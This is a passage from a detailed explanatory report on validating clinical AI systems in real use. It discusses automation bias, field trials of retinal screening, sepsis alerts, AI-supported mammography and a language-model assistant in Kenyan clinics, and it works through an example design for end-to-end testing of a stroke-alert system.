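| Doctor right, rejects wrong advice | 110 of 120 | 28 of 80 |
| Team right | 899 | 863 |

The new program is right for 50 more patients than the old one, but the team of doctors and program is right for 36 fewer. The old program made more mistakes, but the doctors caught most of them.

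The outcome depends on whether doctors also become more willing to accept correct advice. If the new citations raised that rate from 64% to 77%, the team would be right for about 887 patients, still fewer than before. But if doctors had accepted only 34% of the old program's correct advice, the old team would have been right for 848 patients, and a new program with 77% of its correct advice accepted would be an improvement. The two programs' standalone scores are 85% and 90% in every version of this example, so they can't be used to predict which team would be right more often.

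*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* used data from three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants and found that reliance rose only modestly as the AI became more accurate. Greater accuracy alone may therefore not cause a sudden loss of vigilance, which is more plausible when an upgrade also changes how the program presents its answers.

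### When physicians improve on the advice

In an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), physicians did much better than they would have by following an AI system's advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system recommended amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in several groups of complex cases.

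The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six complex cases. The physicians received no advice on one case and one of three forms of advice on the rest. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Form of advice | Optimal decisions if always followed | Optimal decisions observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
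| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

None of the three forms of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice, so the experiment does not establish that the system helped. Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, which shows that presentation matters. The form that would have given the best results if physicians had followed it was the least useful to them in practice.

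Physicians given one recommendation often adjusted it slightly to a neighbouring dose of fluid or drug. They did this more often when the advice was poor, and in those cases the adjusted plans were far more often optimal than plans further from the recommendation. Physicians still showed some automation bias, choosing the exact recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

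Results from other recent experiments vary widely. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. But in the pilot trial in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams of students with a language model were neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies than teams without one. They also talked to one another less, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team using the model chose a wrong answer.

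Estimates of automation bias also depend on the software and the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%). The low rate is reassuring about that product, but the AI was wrong in just 120 of the readings, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled.

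Better interfaces and newer models have narrowed the gap in some studies, though not reliably. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and others, covering 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other. Some recent experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, including Llama 4 Scout in CORA, so they do not show how doctors would respond to software that makes far fewer errors.

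### What written cases leave out

The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study received summaries that other clinicians had prepared, so they did not have to interview a patient, notice an unmentioned symptom or decide which results to include in the prompt. On the other hand, a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, and may catch mistakes that would count as final in an experiment.

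Participants in experiments also face different pressures from people using a system in practice. Those in Kopka and colleagues' study spent about four minutes on the task and received an extra €0.06 for a correct final decision. Someone deciding whether to take a sick child to hospital has much more at stake and may seek several opinions. Nurses on a ward have to respond to a prediction while other patients need them.

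Most of these experiments are also too short to show how people adapt. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists got better at using the AI as they read more cases, because the order of conditions was randomised. Over months of use, staff might learn where a program tends to fail, or they might stop checking it after a long run of correct answers.

In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, experts could judge which treatment looked best, but no patient received it. Finding out whether such advice saves lives requires studies of systems in live use.

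## Field studies and trials of deployed systems

Researchers can observe a system in live use, or they can randomly assign patients or clinicians to care with or without it and compare the results. Observation has been good at explaining why a system with an accurate model disappoints, because the cause is often a problem with a camera, an internet connection or a phone call, which the model's metrics don't measure. Trials are better at measuring how much difference the whole system makes, and some have found substantial benefits.

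### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it is not caught early. Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the photos away to be read, which can take up to ten weeks. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Google's program detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could give a result in under ten minutes.

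Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the program (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the pictures as unreadable. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture and had to refer the patient anyway. Slow connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a morning.

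An accuracy score can overstate how many patients get a correct result if it excludes the pictures the program rejects. Suppose the program rejects the pictures of 200 out of 1,000 patients and reads 95% of the other 800 correctly. Its score is 95%, but only 760 of the 1,000 patients get a correct result.

A component test on ordinary pictures from these clinics would have revealed the rejection rate in advance, and a trial upload at each site would have revealed the delays. No test of the software could have shown how hard it was for patients to travel to a second appointment. The researchers dealt with that problem by changing the referral rule rather than the model. Eye specialists began to review rejected pictures alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was needed (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

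*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The model's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The model and its workflow led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, including those with unreadable images or poor sight. The study had no comparison group of clinics without the model, so it could not show whether more patients received treatment or kept their sight.

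Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with the model and has licensed it to partners in India and Thailand. Other developers have removed the need to upload images. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) describes a program that runs offline on a smartphone camera and detected retinal disease with 99.3% sensitivity and 95.7% specificity, but patients who test positive still have to reach a specialist.

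### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

The main problem with the Epic sepsis model was its poor predictions. Epic supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals, and its model used those records to estimate how likely a patient was to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

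The developer's figures did not hold for patients at another hospital. A component test could find this fault, and Wong and colleagues' study was essentially one, because it compared the model's scores with patients' later records.

The model's second fault was that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A component test could miss this fault if it also counted predictions made after the doctor had begun to act. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. Its AUROC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act.

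Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 that relies less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with the first fault. But it can raise the AUROC without making alerts earlier, so the new version's score is evidence of early warning only if the evaluation applies the same time limit.

At Duke University Hospital, nurses on a rapid-response team monitored the output of a system called Sepsis Watch and phoned doctors in the emergency department about patients at risk. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, cite fieldwork by Madeleine Clare Elish showing that the system relied heavily on these nurses, who had to persuade care teams to pay attention to the output and respond.

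The model's component score would be the same with or without the nurses, so a component test could not have identified the weak point between the alert and the treating doctor. A hospital that installed the model without paying for the nurses' time would have a different system from Duke's. Elish's fieldwork explains how the nurses made the system work but does not measure how much of the benefit depends on them.

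McCradden and colleagues compare a clinical model to a drug, which helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right patients. They argue that evaluators should test the model together with the practices that make it useful, which they call an "intervention ensemble".

### Breast screening in Sweden

McCradden and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which three fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did better than standard care on the outcome their trial measured. Well-known failures can therefore give a misleading picture of the record as a whole. They also give the example of BoneXpert, which estimates the age of a child's bones from an X-ray more accurately than the usual method and makes radiologists significantly faster.

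The largest success described here is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

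The main outcome of the MASAI trial was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than the rate without it. The whole confidence interval lies below that limit, a ratio of 1.20.

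The 12% cut in interval cancers in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval includes 1. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers.

Other results were clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. In this trial,

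sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

This formula and the published rates give the approximate number of cancers found at screening.

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (calculated) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, after the follow-up period, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm also raises sensitivity, so higher sensitivity does not by itself prove that patients benefited.

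Some evidence weighs against the pessimistic reading. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), although these counts were reported only as descriptive results. Finding out whether fewer women die would take a longer and probably larger study.

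The MASAI trial tested an entire screening procedure, including the rule for how many radiologists read each mammogram. Low scores from the program reduced the number of readers, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. That may be one reason why a good detector led to good results in this trial.

### A language-model assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officer's notes for mistakes. Researchers have studied it at several stages, and the results show how much can change while the model stays the same.

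Penda introduced the first version of the decision support system in February 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from that year. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but a score for agreement with guidelines would have missed two problems. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record.

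The second version, introduced in January 2025, used GPT-4o and ran automatically as the clinician typed. It displayed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines its introduction in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access, and the study compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

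In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved hardly more of the problems than those who could not. The tool ran silently for the second group, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. When the staff watched clinicians at work, they saw that many simultaneous requests were slowing the system down, so advice often arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

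An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit during this first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

Penda rewrote the code so that advice came back in under three seconds on average, and adjusted the prompts and alert thresholds. From March it also coached clinicians, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their record of resolving alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the tool than without it in each period.

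| Type of error | First month | After the push for uptake |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49% in the second period, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the second period as evidence for active deployment. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a better model cannot explain the change. But the speed, prompts and thresholds changed along with the coaching, and clinicians had more practice by then, so the study cannot separate these causes.

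The difference between the periods is also less certain than it appears from the table. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives z ≈ 1.8 for treatment errors, 1.3 for diagnostic errors and 2.0 for history-taking; the usual threshold for significance is about 2. The effect on the choice of tests was slightly smaller in the second period. The fall in unresolved alerts is stronger evidence that behaviour changed, but clinicians who know their manager is counting red alerts have a reason to edit the note until the alert clears.

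Patients reported no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial at Penda

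*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, separate trial of the tool's effect on patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

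Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is possible because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Michigan Public (2026) reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

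The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could have detected only a large effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people, roughly 15 times as many as this one analysed. The result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

The researchers also followed 1,000 red alerts from the model's advice to the clinician's decision. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Most of these failures occurred between the alert and the clinician's action, so better advice could not have fixed them. Unlike in the earlier study, Penda added no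 incentives to use the tool, so the trial measured its effect in ordinary use.

The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. If some of them were later in the control group and kept those habits, the tool's effect may have looked smaller than it was.

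### Better notes and better care

In the Penda trial, the panel rated the notes of clinicians with AI Consult higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure, but some of these comparisons involved few patients. The tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

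Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested language model feedback on care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The study included 660 patients, with properly blinded judgments for 491.

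Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback, and most found it helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Checked against laboratory tests, the revised plans also did not detect significantly more cases of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia.

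Much of the loss occurred before the model received any input. A note can be consistent and well written but lack a symptom that the health worker never asked about. The researchers ran what was in effect a component substitution test by giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded. Its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between health workers and physicians. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

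The error reductions at Penda may still be real, because the staff, patients and software were different. But Korom and colleagues' raters also worked from notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Language models' ratings of the same visits showed a larger fall in treatment errors (19–22%) than the physicians' ratings did (13%). Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model would rate favorably.

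### A trial of visit-recording tools

AI scribes are easier to test in a trial because their main promised benefit, saving doctors time, appears at every visit. The randomised trial of 238 physicians mentioned earlier ran for about two months at UCLA Health in California. It assigned physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Nabla produced the 9.5% saving in documentation time, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference.

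Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, but the analysis included all visits by physicians with access. The 9.5% saving is therefore the effect of offering the tool, which is what a health system needs to know before buying licences for everyone. The saving per recorded visit could be larger, but physicians chose when to record and may have chosen the visits where a scribe would help most.

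The trial supports a claim about time. A trial that measured how many errors in the drafts remained in the signed record, or harmed a patient, would need a different outcome measure and probably many more visits.

### Confounding, cost and delay

The main weakness of observational studies is confounding, in which something other than the software differs between the groups and affects the result. If a hospital finds that patients do better when doctors respond quickly to a sepsis alert, the reason may be that those doctors had fewer patients that day or that the patients were easier to diagnose. Comparing a hospital before and after installation has a similar problem, because staff, training and patients change over time. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers have measured.

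Random assignment deals with most of this, but it works less well when the software affects people in both groups. Clinicians in the Penda trial worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Both would make the groups more alike. Randomizing whole clinics would reduce this mixing, but such a trial has far fewer units to compare and usually needs more patients.

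Trials are also slow. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, but counting interval cancers took two more years of follow-up, so the final results appeared more than three years after enrolment ended. The Penda trial was published in June 2026, almost a year after its last enrolment, and by then GPT-4o was well behind the best models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer versions to reason better.

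Part of this result would still hold with a newer model. The panel approved of 92% of the red-alert advice, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. A better model in the same workflow could raise the approval rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the hospital would still need to get clinicians to fully follow more of the advice.

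## How an end-to-end validation is designed

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects strokes caused by a clot blocking a large artery in the brain. Specialists can often remove the clot through a tube inserted at the groin (thrombectomy), but the benefit usually shrinks with delay. The hospital buys three components from three suppliers. A router picks out the images from CT angiograms, scans that show the arteries after an injection of dye, and forwards them. A detector scores each angiogram from 0 to 1 for a blockage. If the score is above a threshold, an alerting app uses a foundation model to combine it with the patient's notes in a short message, then sends that to the stroke team's phones.

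All three suppliers report good component metrics, but the hospital still has to find out whether the complete system alerts the right people about the right patients in time. The system and its test results are invented, but the published studies cited with them show what can go wrong at each step.

### Boundary, settings and acceptance limits

The hospital starts by deciding where the system ends. If it ends with the message, the outcome is a correct alert on the right phone within a set time. If it ends with treatment, the outcome is the time from the patient's arrival to the start of thrombectomy, known as door-to-groin time. The hospital can use the alert as the outcome while the system runs on stored or hidden data, and door-to-groin time once staff act on the messages. In both cases the test has to begin with the files as they leave the scanner, because a test that begins with images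 somebody has already selected leaves out the router.

Next, the hospital records everything that could change the result, including the version of each component and of the foundation model, the prompt, the detector's threshold, the scanner settings, the file format and the source of the on-call rota. It also records inputs that seem minor. In *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke*, Mair, White and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program, e-CTA, and compared its results for 20 patients with and without an ordinary CT scan alongside the angiogram. Without the ordinary scan, the program no longer found one patient's blockage, changed another patient's score for blood supply, and failed to process two angiograms. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* recommends locking the whole pipeline, its version and its threshold before any external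 validation.

The hospital then writes down its acceptance limits before anyone sees a result. It might require the system to send a correct alert within five minutes for at least 80% of patients with a blockage, send false alerts for at most 10% of patients without one, and attach no result to the wrong patient in 3,000 consecutive scans.

A clearly stated limit can still be too loose. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's mammography program with the first human reader on 115,973 past examinations. They decided beforehand that the program's sensitivity and specificity could each be up to 5 percentage points lower than the reader's. The program passed, with a sensitivity of 54.1% compared with the reader's 43.7% and a specificity of 94.3% compared with the reader's 95.2%. But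 the first readers recalled only 5.5% of women for more tests, so a program whose specificity was 5 points lower could have nearly doubled recalls and still passed.

### Choosing the cases

The safest sample is every patient with a suspected stroke over some period, including those whose scans were blurred, incomplete or missing. Mair and colleagues submitted 668 angiograms to the program e-CTA, which failed to process 123 of them (18%). The program agreed with experts about the presence and side of a large blockage in 69.4% of the scans it processed, but in 56.6% of all scans submitted. Patients whose scans failed were also about ten years older than the rest, so leaving them out would have made the test population younger than the real one.

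The 18% figure does not predict how often the program would fail in a hospital. Most failures occurred while the researchers were uploading old scans by hand, and one British hospital with a live connection processed 98.8% of its scans. A hospital therefore has to measure its own rate. This matters especially for an alerting system, because staff get no phone alert either when a scan is normal or when the program fails to process it.

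The sample should cover each scanner in use. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Kelly and colleagues found a recall rate of 10.9% on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% on its older one. The hospital can add examples of rare problems but should report them separately, because they would distort the rates for ordinary patients.

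Experts then need to establish which patients had a blockage. A second AI product would be cheaper but is a poor substitute. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* compared two commercial stroke programs. Each missed nine blockages, including six that both missed, so using one program to check the other would have hidden most of its misses.

### How many cases and combinations

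Suppose the system attaches no result to the wrong patient in n scans. If the true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact formula for small safety studies. Once n is above about 30, 3/n is a good approximation. Solving for n gives the number of cases a test needs.

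| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one failure occurs, the number of cases needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. Even a system that fails once in 3,000 scans on average, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 scans without a failure. The hospital should therefore decide in advance whether it will extend the test after one failure or reject the system.

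The calculation also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 300 of the 3,000 scans came from the hospital's older scanner, finding no failures among them rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 on that scanner, but not 1 in 1,000.

The count must also include only cases in which the failure could have happened. The system can miss a blockage only in a patient who has one. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 points either way, the hospital needs

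n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 196

patients with a blockage. If one suspected stroke in ten involves a large blockage, that means scanning about 1,960 patients.

Testing every combination of components is rarely practical. Bedi and colleagues had eight options for each of three roles, which made 512 combinations. They tested only 26, about 5%, citing the computation required. Testing all 512 on their 1,190 cases would have required 609,280 diagnoses, and a fourth role with eight options would have raised the number of combinations to 4,096.

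A developer can instead start with one combination and replace one model at a time. With eight models and three roles, this means testing 22 systems, but it can miss two models that work well only together. A hospital needs to validate only the combination it will install. The result applies to that combination and not to others built from the same suppliers' products.

### From replay to live use

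In a replay, engineers run stored cases through the complete system in the order the events happened. They must hide anything staff did not know at the time, such as a radiologist's later report. A replay is quick to repeat and cannot harm anyone, but it does not test the live connections or show how staff would respond.

The next stage is a silent trial, in which the system receives current patients' scans as they arrive, but the app logs its messages instead of sending them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out cases from its original dataset. In the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

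The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was an interface problem. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. Because the researchers had used these patients to find the fault, they ran a second silent trial on new patients, in which the retrained model had an AUROC of about 0.91.

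A silent trial can also reveal a badly set threshold, which does not affect AUROC. Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography program silently at 12 sites on 9,266 cases. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the replay when they defined cancers the same way. But the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016 and ran the trial in 2023. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, the second of which was still about twice the human rate.

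For the stroke system, the log should show how many scans arrived, how long each step took and whether each alert was correct. The hospital can also record when staff recognised each blockage without the system's help. The time between the hidden alert and that recognition gives an optimistic estimate of how much time the system could save. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring outcomes like this, which are closely related to the intended benefit for patients. The hospital must decide beforehand what happens if the system finds a blockage that the doctors have missed, because keeping the alert hidden could harm the patient.

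*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical metrics such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true of the patients. No formal guidelines existed for running these trials. An international group called Project CANAIRI is now writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

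If the silent trial meets the limits, the hospital can begin a supervised pilot. The app sends real alerts to one team, radiologists still read every scan, and a named person can switch the system off. Observers record who opened each alert, what they did next and how many false alarms the team received. The earlier stages cannot supply this information, and the Penda trial showed how often staff fail to act on correct alerts.

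A pilot at one hospital is usually too small to show whether patients get treatment sooner. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test at four stroke centres in the Houston area. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the centres started without the software's alerts and switched them on one at a time. The order was random, except that the academic centre went last because it needed more time to prepare. All four centres sent scans to the software from the beginning so that engineers could fix the connections before staff began receiving alerts.

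Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the software reduced door-to-groin time by 11.2 minutes. The stepped-wedge design helps to separate this effect from gradual improvements in care, and the estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the date. They found no difference in how many patients could live independently afterwards. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but this comparison was unadjusted, and an 11-minute reduction seems unlikely to explain so large a fall. The software came with a group messaging service, so researchers cannot tell from the trial how much of the reduction was due to the detector, though a hospital that wants to buy the whole package does not need to know this.

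### Matching the evidence to the risk

Not every product needs all of these stages. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2025) proposes a framework of study designs for clinical AI. According to Purdue University's *New Translational Roadmap Promises Faster, Safer AI in Healthcare*, the amount of evidence depends on the tool's risk, and data from routine care supplement trials that would be slow and expensive. By this reasoning, a program that only reorders a radiologist's reading list might go into use after a silent trial and a pilot. The stroke system would need a prospective study if doctors came to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a scan was normal.

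Researchers have also agreed on reporting guidelines for most of the stages.

| Stage | What the hospital learns about the stroke system | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whether alerts are right for past patients | STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy |
| Silent trial | Whether they are still right on live data | None specific to silent trials |
| Supervised pilot | How staff use the alerts | DECIDE-AI, for early clinical evaluation |
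| Randomised trial | Whether treatment starts sooner | CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials |

These guidelines cover what researchers should disclose, not how well a system must perform, so a paper can follow DECIDE-AI in full and still describe a system that performs too poorly to be used.

Component scores remain useful within such a programme. *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting* describes a validation of software that outlines lung tumours. The validation used overlap scores on five datasets, increasingly different from the original data, to check whether the outlines were accurate at different sites. It also examined the model's failures and tested what happens when end users work with the outlines.

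### Finding the component at fault

Suppose the replay includes 200 patients with a blockage, and the correct alert arrives on time for 150 of them. That is 75%, below the hospital's minimum of 80%, and each supplier blames the other two.

Engineers can start tracing an error from the logs if every component's input, output, version and time were recorded under a single case number. For example, a log might show that the router sent the detector images of a patient's neck, in which the detector correctly found no blocked brain artery. But engineers cannot tell from the logs alone how many more alerts would be correct if the router worked perfectly, because a later component might fail on the same patients.

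In a component substitution test, engineers replace the router's output with images that a radiographer has chosen and rerun everything after the router. They then also replace the detector's output with an expert's reading of those images.

| What the engineers supply | Correct alerts on time, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 |
| Correct images | 166 |
| Correct images and an expert's reading | 184 |

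Correct images alone would raise the result to 83%, above the limit. A perfect detector would then add 18 correct alerts. The remaining 16 failures come from the app, which might be sending messages to doctors who have gone off duty. Without this breakdown, the hospital might have spent its money on a better detector, even though the current one accounts for only about a third of the failures.

The engineers should run the same substitutions on patients without a blockage, because a change that catches more blockages may also cause more false alerts. They should accept a repair only if the complete system improves on cases they did not use to find the fault.

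In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied this method to a system that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities in the picture, another writes possible captions from the list, and the last chooses the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 images, then had workers judge the final captions.

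| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
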